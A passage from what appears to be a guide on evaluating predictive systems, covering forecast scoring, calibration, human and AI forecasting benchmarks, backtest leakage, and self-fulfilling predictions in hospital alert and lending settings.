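Finally, the overseer should publish all the results, or at least share them with everyone deciding whether to use the system. A hospital can commit itself to this by announcing the test before it begins, so that others will notice if no results appear.

### Following up a sample of the negatives

Finding out what happened to the people the system did not flag takes the most time. In the worked example, if a clinician needs 15 minutes to review a chart, the 200 patients with alerts take 50 hours and the 800 without take another 200. Staff could reasonably object that this would take time away from patient care.

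The hospital could save 150 hours by reviewing a random sample of 200 of the 800 patients. It should find about 10 who deteriorated, and since each reviewed patient represents four, it would estimate 40 missed cases. The true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 70, which puts the alert's sensitivity between roughly 12 and 33 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the alert misses most cases.

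The hospital can improve its estimate by sampling more heavily where it expects to find misses. Suppose it reviews all 100 patients whose scores fell just short of an alert, plus a random 100 of the other 700. If it finds 12 cases in the first group and 4 in the second, each of those 4 counts as seven, and the estimate is 12 + 28, or 40 again. Without this weighting, the hospital would wrongly calculate a rate of 8 percent (16 cases in 200 charts) instead of 5 percent (40 in 800).

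Computers can do much of the counting if the outcome is already in the records, as deaths and transfers to intensive care usually are. Dutta and colleagues identified sepsis automatically in nearly 200,000 visits and checked the method by reviewing 35 randomly chosen patient records. Such a small review takes little effort, but even if all 35 were right, by the rule of three the error rate could still be almost 9 percent.

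To find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a lender has to risk money on some of them. A lender that rejects 10,000 applicants could pick 100 at random and lend each of them $1,000. If 30 of them repaid nothing, the lender would lose $30,000 in principal and learn roughly how often the program turns away people who would have repaid. Random approval is unacceptable when a mistake could get someone killed, as in releasing a violent prisoner, so some outcomes in those cases will have to remain unknown.

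## Scoring forecasts against a simple baseline

A complete log shows an overseer every hit and miss, but the totals mean little without a comparison. A *baseline* is a forecasting method so simple that anyone could use it, such as predicting the base rate for every case. *Skill* is how much better a predictor does than its baseline.

### Why the percentage correct misleads

In 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued regular tornado forecasts for 18 regions. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* counts 2,803 forecasts, of which 100 called for tornadoes. Finley was right 96.6 percent of the time. But tornadoes occurred in only 51 cases, so someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 percent of the time. Critics raised this problem within months, and *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) treats the dispute as a turning point in the history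 of checking forecasts.

Finley's forecasts were still informative. Tornadoes followed 28 of the 100 forecasts that called for them and only 23 of the other 2,703. The weather research center CAWCR, in *Finley Tornados*, calculates a 36 percent improvement over chance, where "chance" means issuing the same number of tornado warnings at random. But never forecasting a tornado would have scored a higher percentage correct, because tornadoes are rare and that measure counts a missed tornado as no worse than a false alarm.

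Yes-or-no forecasts also leave out how sure the forecaster was. A forecast of a 30 percent chance of a tornado is useful to a farmer, but a percentage-correct score counts it as a "no".

### Scores for probabilities

The *Brier score* is the usual measure for forecasts stated as probabilities. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *y* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and square the result. The score is the average over all forecasts:

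*Brier score = average of (p − y)²*

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

The *logarithmic score* is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The best possible score is 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. For an event that happens, lowering the forecast from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the logarithmic score from −2.3 to −4.6. A forecaster who gives 0 percent to something that happens scores minus infinity, and later successes cannot raise that average.

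A *skill score* compares either measure with a baseline. For the Brier score:

*skill score = 1 − (predictor's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)*

A predictor that matches the baseline has a skill score of 0 percent, a perfect one scores 100 percent, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative score. If the base rate is *b*, a forecaster who always states it has an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*).

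Both scores are *proper*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance and reports 70 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. The expected score worsens to 0.30 if they report 100 percent and to 0.25 if they report 50 percent. In general, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², so misreporting adds the square of the difference between the reported and believed probabilities.

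Other plausible measures lack this property. The percentage correct gives a forecast of 51 percent the same credit as one of 100 percent. The average gap between forecast and outcome, without the squaring, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely expects a gap of 0.42 after reporting 70 percent, but only 0.30 after reporting 100 percent. A vendor paid by that measure would therefore have an incentive to make its software's forecasts more extreme than the evidence justifies.

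### One hundred forecasts, scored in full

Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 90 percent to each of ten events and 10 percent to each of ninety others, and 20 of the 100 events happen.

| Forecast | Cases | Events | Correct as yes or no | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30 |
| 10% | 90 | 14 | 76 | 14 × 0.81 + 76 × 0.01 = 12.10 |
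| Total | 100 | 20 | 82 | 15.40 |

The predictor is 82 percent accurate, and always saying "no" would be 80 percent accurate. The predictor's Brier score is 0.154 (15.40/100), compared with 0.160 (0.2 × 0.8) for always forecasting 20 percent. Its skill score relative to that constant forecast is about 4 percent.

On the logarithmic score, however, the predictor did very slightly worse than the base rate (−0.5009 against −0.5004). It lost slightly more on its 18 confident mistakes than it gained by sorting the cases. When two proper scores rank a predictor and its baseline differently, the predictor's advantage is probably too small to rely on.

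The lead over the baseline could also easily be luck. It is 0.006 per forecast, with a standard error of about 0.023, so a predictor with no real advantage would show a lead at least this large about 40 percent of the time. If the pattern stayed the same, the overseer would need more than 5,000 cases to clearly distinguish the lead from chance.

The baseline in this example has a small unfair advantage because it uses the 20 percent rate, and nobody knew beforehand that exactly 20 of the 100 events would happen. If the previous year's rate had been 15 percent, a forecaster using that figure would have scored 0.1625, and the predictor's skill would be about 5 percent. An overseer should fix both the definition of the event and the baseline in advance, using earlier data for the baseline.

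An average over mixed questions can also hide the skill that matters. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events that each have a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Another, who knows nothing about the rare events but improves the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. If the rare events are the ones that kill patients, the overseer should score them separately.

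### Splitting the score into three parts

Murphy, the historian of the Finley dispute, also worked out a standard way to split the Brier score:

*Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty*

*Uncertainty* measures how hard the events were to predict from the base rate alone. It equals *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.160 here, and the predictor does not affect it.

*Reliability* measures how far the stated probabilities were from how often the event occurred, so lower is better. The event occurred in 60 percent of the ten cases forecast at 90 percent and in 15.6 percent of the ninety cases forecast at 10 percent. Squaring each gap and weighting it by the number of cases gives (10 × 0.3² + 90 × 0.056²)/100, or about 0.012.

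*Resolution* measures how well the predictor separated likely cases from unlikely ones, regardless of the probabilities it assigned them. It compares each group's observed frequency with the overall 20 percent, which gives (10 × 0.4² + 90 × 0.044²)/100, or about 0.018. The three parts give 0.012 − 0.018 + 0.160 = 0.154.

The predictor's wrong probabilities therefore cancelled about two-thirds of what it gained from sorting the cases. If it had given the same two groups probabilities of 60 percent and 16 percent, its Brier score would have been 0.142 and its skill about 11 percent. The evidence for the sorting is also stronger than the evidence for the overall score. If the predictor had picked its ten cases at random, there would have been only about a 0.4 percent chance that six or more of them happened.

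An overseer who saw only the 4 percent might discard a useful predictor, and one who believed the 90 percent figures would overreact to them. It is better to keep the ranking and replace the probabilities. The corrected probabilities need to be tested on new cases because they were chosen to fit these 100.

### Reading a calibration plot

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor is well calibrated, events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. A calibration plot puts the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of those events that happened on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. The predictor in the example has one point far below the diagonal, because events it gave 90 percent happened only 60 percent of the time, and one slightly above it, because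 events it gave 10 percent happened 15.6 percent of the time. This is the usual pattern of overconfidence, with high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low.

The precision of each point on the plot depends on how many cases it represents. With six events in ten cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent, which just excludes 90 percent but gives little idea of the right figure. Estimating a frequency near 50 percent to within ten percentage points takes about 100 cases, and to within five points almost 400. A plot with ten groups of equal size therefore needs about 1,000 forecasts to reach even the ten-point margin. Real forecasts often cluster near zero, so the high-risk groups, which matter most on a ward, have the fewest cases.

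Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in a single plot. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Similarly, software calibrated over a whole hospital might overstate the risk in surgery and understate it in oncology.

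A program can be perfectly calibrated without helping a nurse decide which patients to check. If 5 percent of patients deteriorate, a program that gives every patient a score of 5 percent is perfectly calibrated. Its reliability, which measures calibration error, is zero, and its resolution is also zero because every patient gets the same score.

Paleka and colleagues give a sharper example, in which a better forecaster looks worse calibrated. One hundred cardinals meet to elect a pope, and forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of being elected. A forecaster who gives all of them 1 percent is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred is elected. Another gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners becomes pope, a rate of 20 percent rather than the predicted 10, so this forecaster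 looks poorly calibrated. Yet the second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, a skill of about 14 percent. Part of the apparent miscalibration comes from the small sample, because five cases can't produce a frequency of 10 percent.

### What tournaments found about human forecasters

Tetlock's long-run study *Expert Political Judgment*, which recorded experts' excuses for failed forecasts, also compared their forecasts with simple baselines. It covers 284 experts and roughly 82,000 probability estimates. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Events the experts had called impossible happened about 15 percent of the time, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain did not happen. Experts who drew on many ideas did better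 than those who explained everything with one.

The results were better when researchers looked for good forecasters instead of studying experts in general. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project's combined forecasts beat a control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second.

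The project gave the name *superforecasters* to the top 2 percent of its volunteers each year. Roughly 70 percent of them reached the top group again the following year, compared with the 2 percent or so expected if the ranking had been pure luck. Some of that persistence may have come from the project putting superforecasters on teams together, since teams did better than individuals. Luck alone cannot explain the persistence, but a single year's ranking can still depend a good deal on chance, since about 30 percent did not repeat.

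### AI forecasters on live benchmarks in 2026

A *live* benchmark contains questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known one. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. When it began in 2024, expert forecasters clearly outperformed the best language model on a set of 200 questions.

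The gap then narrowed. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an update from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. In a later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute reported that superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026.

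In July 2026, the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters overall gave a p-value of 0.41, and the same test gave 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The tests found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, but that doesn't establish that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

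Metaculus, the forecasting site, runs a separate contest between AI systems and ten of its professional forecasters. It scores them head to head, using the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. Wilson (2026) gives the whole series of scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each score into how far the bots' probability for the actual outcome typically fell below the professionals'.

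| Season | Top bots' average score against professionals | Bots' typical shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. The design is also hard to game. In the spring season, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose the team's ten bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so a lucky run on the shared questions could not get a bot selected.

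De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* in August that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is also open to people. A year earlier, De Neufville, who works with one of the competing AI companies, had thought that the best models couldn't match good human forecasters. By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. Alexander thinks no one has yet tested how far this extends to other kinds of questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

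The strongest criticism is about the human forecasts used for comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench's superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the age of the human baseline among its caveats and promised a new human round for the fall. The Metaculus contest collects new human forecasts every season, which avoids this problem, and its results also show humans and AI nearly level.

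A second criticism is that an AI system can look skilled by repeating a market price it was given. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price in the question unchanged. On the benchmark's index, where always saying 50 percent scores 50, copying the price scores 70.9. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75 percent) did no better than copying. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent forecasting ability came from the prompt.

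Dominus also compared each entry with the market price on the day forecasts were due. This is a harder test, since that price is ten days newer than the one given in the question. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Tested individually, Cassi's system and the superforecasters appear to beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Testing these two individually is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

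For an overseer, the spread between AI systems matters more than the record of the best ones. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the top ten were almost level with them. A vendor can truthfully say that AI now matches elite human forecasters, even if its own product is worse than a market price available for free. Scores on elections and stock prices are also weak evidence about a sepsis program, which needs its own baseline, such as the simple checklist the ward used before.

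### Tests on past events

Live tests are slow, so developers often *backtest* a model by asking it to forecast past events as though from an earlier date. Information from after that date can reach the model in several ways, and the test then measures memory as well as forecasting skill.

The most obvious way for an outcome to reach a model is through its training data. Text written in 2025, for example, may include the result of a 2024 election. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee the model has no later information. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, produced answers denying any knowledge of later events. When a prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model produced the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. The date might have been a guess,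 since newspapers had already discussed a November visit.

Search tools can also give a model information from after the forecast date. Web pages change after their publication date, and search engines rank old pages using what people later found important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

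The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a test in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only a "no" could be settled by then, and a model that knows the date of the test can work out the answer. Paleka and colleagues found shortcuts of this kind in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in a benchmark by Halawi and colleagues, and in at least 10 percent of those in one by Tao and colleagues. Questions written from news reports can also reveal their answers, because nobody would think to ask them beforehand. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

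Even slight leakage can greatly improve a forecast's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as a pull on the honest forecast toward the true outcome. If a model would have given 40 percent to an event that happened, its Brier score without leakage would be 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, the forecast becomes 70 percent and the score falls to 0.09. This removes three-quarters of the error. In general, a pull of strength *w* removes a share *w*(2 − *w*). The effect is largest on events that surprised people, which are also the events that make a predictor look brilliant.

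The standard check for leakage is whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie found this check unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, which auditors would take for leakage. A model's training data is more informative about the period just after its cutoff than about later periods, so its accuracy can fall over time without any leakage. Zhang and Stadie also prove that auditors can't distinguish this effect from leakage using only forecasts and outcomes, however many questions the test has.

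They propose using outside information to check for leakage. If a model's accuracy drops abruptly at its training cutoff, leakage is the likely cause, since accuracy should decline gradually without it. An auditor can also run the same questions through an older model that could not have seen the answers and compare how the two models' accuracy changes over time. An overseer who can do neither should treat a backtest only as a reason to run a live test.

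The further ahead a system predicts, the longer a live test takes. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new system on its main leaderboard and posts preliminary results after about ten, but these early results can mislead. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but by April, with more questions settled, three had fallen below them. A lender testing five-year default predictions has to wait five years, and will probably have replaced the software by then.

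Collecting enough cases adds to the wait. The predictor in the worked example needed more than 5,000 cases to show a clear lead, which takes about a year at 100 a week. A shorter test can be inconclusive. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a backtest in which its system narrowly beat the superforecasters' median, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. It also reports a live test on 64 prediction markets over less than two weeks, but acknowledges that the test was too small to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

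### Correlated questions

Even a long live test can contain less evidence than it seems to, because the answers to many of its questions may depend on the same thing. A day before the US midterm elections of November 2026, superforecasters and Polymarket traders had both given probabilities for 16 Senate races. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, on the assumption that the Democrat would win the undecided race in Alaska.

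Five states account for the whole lead. Superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than the market did in Iowa (52 percent against 43), Kansas (55 against 53), Michigan (84 against 75), Ohio (85 against 74) and South Carolina (30 against 26), and Democrats won all five. If Republicans had done better that night and won those states, the superforecasters would have finished about 0.03 behind. They may well have judged the races better, but the results in different states tended to move together, so their success is closer to one good call about the national mood than to five separate ones. In Alaska, they gave the Republican a higher chance than the market did, and a Republican win there would have increased their lead, so they did not simply lean Democratic everywhere.

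If the results on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, *n* questions carry roughly as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 16 races are equivalent to about three independent ones. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, 100 questions are equivalent to about nine, and adding more questions with the same correlation can never raise that number above ten.

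Correlation between questions also undermines the reward for honesty. If 20 questions all depend on an evenly matched election, honest forecasts of 50 percent get a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who assumes one winner gets either 0 or 1, which is worse on average (0.5), but half the time this gambler finishes first with a perfect score. Gambling is therefore the better strategy in a contest that rewards only first place. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to structuring the answers to win instead of making each as accurate as possible. An overseer who picks the top performer from a leaderboard risks picking such a gambler, whether or not anyone intended the bet.

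The remedy is to group questions that share a cause, average the score within each group, and judge the predictor by how consistently it beats the baseline across groups. A hospital could group its alerts by month, since a single flu outbreak or change in laboratory practice can affect every score on the ward at once. Twelve months of alerts would then count as about twelve results, even if the log holds 10,000 alerts.

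## Judging a predictor whose predictions change the outcome

Finley's tornado forecasts had no effect on tornadoes, so anyone could score them by checking whether a tornado occurred. A hospital alert is harder to score because staff respond to it, so the score partly measures what they did. If they treat the patient and the patient recovers, the alert counts as a false alarm. If they decide the patient is beyond help and reduce care, the patient may die and the alert counts as a hit.

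A *self-fulfilling* prediction helps to bring about the outcome it states, and a *self-defeating* one helps to prevent it. The problem predates AI. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) lists Merton, Morgenstern and Simon among the 20th-century authors who considered it a central issue for the social sciences. Machine learning researchers study it under the name *performative prediction*, a field that *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

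### A worthless flag with a good record

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 40 percent risk of dying. A program flags 200 of them at random. Staff believe the flagged patients are dying anyway and reduce their care, which raises their risk to 80 percent.

| | Died | Survived | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (200) | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Not flagged (800) | 320 | 480 | 40% |

The flag contained no information about the patients, yet flagged patients died twice as often as the others. Its AUC is therefore 0.63, rather than the 0.5 expected from an uninformative flag. If the program gave flagged patients an 80 percent risk and everyone else 40 percent, it would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier skill score of about 10 percent. The partly useful predictor in the worked example of 100 forecasts scored only 4 percent.

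None of the earlier safeguards would reveal the problem with this flag. Even if the hospital defined death precisely, logged every prediction in advance and counted every patient, a longer record would only make the flag look more convincing. The only warning sign is the rise in total deaths from 400 to 480, which the hospital might blame on sicker patients.

A useful warning can look worthless for the opposite reason. Suppose a program correctly flags 200 patients who have a 20 percent risk of deterioration, while the other 800 have a 5 percent risk. Staff treat the flagged patients promptly, which lowers their risk to 5 percent too and prevents 30 emergencies. In the log, 10 of the 200 flagged patients and 40 of the other 800 will have deteriorated, the same figures as for the useless alert in the section on counting misses.

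Something similar may have happened at 11 hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, which began automatically alerting rapid response teams when Epic's deterioration score put a patient in the highest-risk category. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent. If the score had implied a 23 percent risk of death for those patients, it would now seem to overstate their risk. The raw figures show a 24 percent fall in the odds of death, but the study's risk-adjusted estimate was 18 percent, so changes in the mix of patients probably explain part of the fall. Other improvements in care during the same period may explain another part.

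### When people adapt to a prediction about themselves

The person a prediction describes can also change the outcome. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four online studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants chose without knowing the prediction, but they knew it was final and that their choice could not change the boxes' contents.

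Taking both boxes therefore always paid a dollar more than taking only Box B. Someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may still take only Box B, reasoning that people who do so are the ones who find $3 in it.

| Study | Participants | Took only Box B when an AI made the prediction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 41% | 26% with a random wheel |
| 2 | 601 | 45%, or 42% after chatting with the AI | 15.3% with a random generator |
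| 3 (hypothetical choices about jobs and phone plans) | 303 | 26.7% | 10.6% with no prediction, 36.6% with a human expert |

No algorithm predicted anything in these studies. In the second study, participants knew nothing about the AI's record but estimated, on average, that it would be right about 62 percent of the time.

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction and the outcome after each one. For half, the AI always predicted "only Box B", and for the rest it always predicted "both boxes". These arbitrary predictions were right 50.7 percent of the time in the first round and 59.2 percent in the fifth.

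The whole increase came from the group for whom the AI always predicted "both boxes". By the last round, only 30.6 percent of that group still took Box B alone, so the prediction was right for about 69 percent of them. In the other group, accuracy stayed near one half. Naito and Shirado call the pattern self-fulfilling, but it may not have required any faith in AI. Box B was always empty in the group where accuracy rose, so people who took it alone earned nothing and could have learned from the payoffs to take both boxes.

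The prediction still caused the change, because it determined the payoffs. Lending can work the same way. If a program classifies a borrower as risky, the lender may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

Naito and Shirado suggest that observers who look only at the results may conclude that such an AI can predict people. This is an inference, because the study had no observers, and its participants were barely misled. Their overall average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58 percent, rising by about one point per round in the group where accuracy increased and falling slightly faster in the other. But participants could see that the AI kept repeating the same prediction, which an outsider who saw only the hit rate would not know.

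### Why accuracy cannot settle the question

In performative prediction, the chance of an outcome depends on the prediction as well as the facts of the case. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a change in the data that the model causes when people start using it. Error is then usually measured by *performative risk*, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes as a measure of performance that accounts for the model's effect on future data.

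A model can do well on this measure and still be harmful. Suppose the staff in the first example give normal care to patients forecast at 40 percent and reduced care to patients forecast at 80 percent. A program that forecasts 40 percent for every patient will be accurate, and so will one that forecasts 80 percent for every patient, but twice as many patients will die under the second. Perdomo proves that accurate prediction is always achievable, however predictions influence the outcome, but also shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

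van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when good measured performance can accompany worse outcomes for patients. In their main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and it treats only the patients whom the model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the people who would have benefited.

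In a hypothetical example, the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumors, of whom 70 survive six months with or without treatment, and 100 with fast-growing tumors, of whom 50 survive with treatment and 30 without it. When the hospital treats everyone, the model's AUC is 0.60. When it follows the model and withholds treatment from the patients with fast-growing tumors, 20 more patients die and the AUC rises to 0.70.

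The proof covers a simple case. The model divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, it now treats only one of the groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment therefore changes for only one group, and the AUC rises if that change widens the gap between the two groups' outcomes. Whether a wider gap is good news depends on whose outcomes moved:

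| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a bad forecast | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. A successful alert belongs in the last row. When high-risk patients are treated for the first time because of an alert, their outcomes move closer to everyone else's, which makes the model look worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. They suggest that their result could help explain findings such as the low AUC that Michigan researchers measured for Epic's first sepsis model, but they offer no evidence that successful treatment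 lowered it.

Calibration is no better a test of benefit. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference to the outcome. Stable calibration would therefore mean that the model had no effect on patients' outcomes, though a vendor might present it as a sign of reliability.

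Real hospitals are more complicated than this, because doctors already treat some patients and not others, and risk scores have more than two values. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore offer the table as a way to look for harm after a hospital has introduced a model without proper testing. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

### Hiding the predictions

The simplest remedy is a *silent trial*, which hides the system's live predictions from staff. Tests of Epic's second sepsis model in and around Boston did this. In the first example, a silent trial would lead staff to treat flagged patients normally, and 40 percent of them would die, the same rate as other patients. The results would show that the flag has no predictive value.

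Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, tested a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the software made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024 and stored it where clinicians could not see it. This method also works for chatbots. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* tested ChatGPT and Gemini on an intensive care unit's patients without showing the clinical teams the answers.

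A silent trial removes only the new system's influence. If doctors have long given less care to a certain group of patients, a model trained on their records will predict more deaths in that group, and those predictions will look accurate in the silent trial. The trial also cannot show whether anyone would benefit from seeing the predictions. Silent trials can be slow, too. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a model running silently at Amsterdam UMC that forecasts hospitalization or death within two years, so each prediction can take that long to check.

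*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led by researchers at Adelaide University, found large variation in the methods and measures hospitals use, and notes that there are no formal guidelines. An overseer who hears that a system "passed a silent trial" should ask what the trial measured and who could see the system's output.

### Withholding predictions at random

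A hospital learns more if it shows some predictions and hides others at random. The hidden predictions reveal how accurate the system is when nobody responds to it, and comparing them with the ones shown reveals what the response does. Here are the death rates from the first example and the deterioration rates from the second, with half of the flags hidden:

| Patients | Worthless flag, reduced care | Useful warning, prompt treatment |
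|---|---|---|
| Flagged, staff told | 80% | 5% |
| Flagged, staff not told | 40% | 20% |
| Not flagged | 40% | 5% |

Without the middle row, an overseer would keep the worthless flag and drop the useful warning.

Withholding action on a prediction is easiest to justify when little is at stake. The hospital study in *From prediction to practice* used a model to predict which patients would miss their MRI appointments. After a silent test, the researchers randomly assigned the patients most likely to miss an appointment to receive a reminder call or no reminder. The calls were meant to prevent the absences the model predicted, and the group without calls shows how many of those patients would have missed their scans without a reminder.

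Researchers have also done this with predictions of death. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a trial in which an AI system read the heart tracings of 15,965 hospital patients, and doctors in only one arm received warnings about those at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert arm died, compared with 4.3 percent in the control arm. Among patients with high-risk tracings, 0.2 percent in the alert arm died of heart problems, compared with 2.4 percent in the control arm. Someone who saw only the alert arm might have dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

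The second comparison is imprecise. The estimated risk with alerts was 7 percent of the risk without them, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 to 56 percent. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, which probably explains some of the benefit. The researchers say they have not yet established exactly how the alerts reduced deaths.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that needs no trained model. It assigns the predictions themselves at random and checks whether the two groups' outcomes differ. Comparing the outcomes of a real predictor's "yes" and "no" cases would not be enough, because the predictor may have sorted the cases correctly. The formula for the number of cases needed in each group is:

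*N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) ÷ 2d²*

Here *s* is the sum of the two outcome rates and *d* is the difference between them. For death rates of 40 and 80 percent, the formula gives a minimum of about 12 patients per group. For 40 and 42 percent, it gives about 4,600. With groups this small, the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so a real test would miss the effect about half the time. Doubling the number of patients raises the chance of detecting it to roughly 80 percent. The formula assumes that the prediction affects everyone equally.

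No hospital could ethically tell doctors that randomly chosen patients are dying, but it can use the same arithmetic to help plan how many real predictions to withhold. The arithmetic also shows that a modest harm could go unnoticed for years on a single ward.

### Testing the whole decision process

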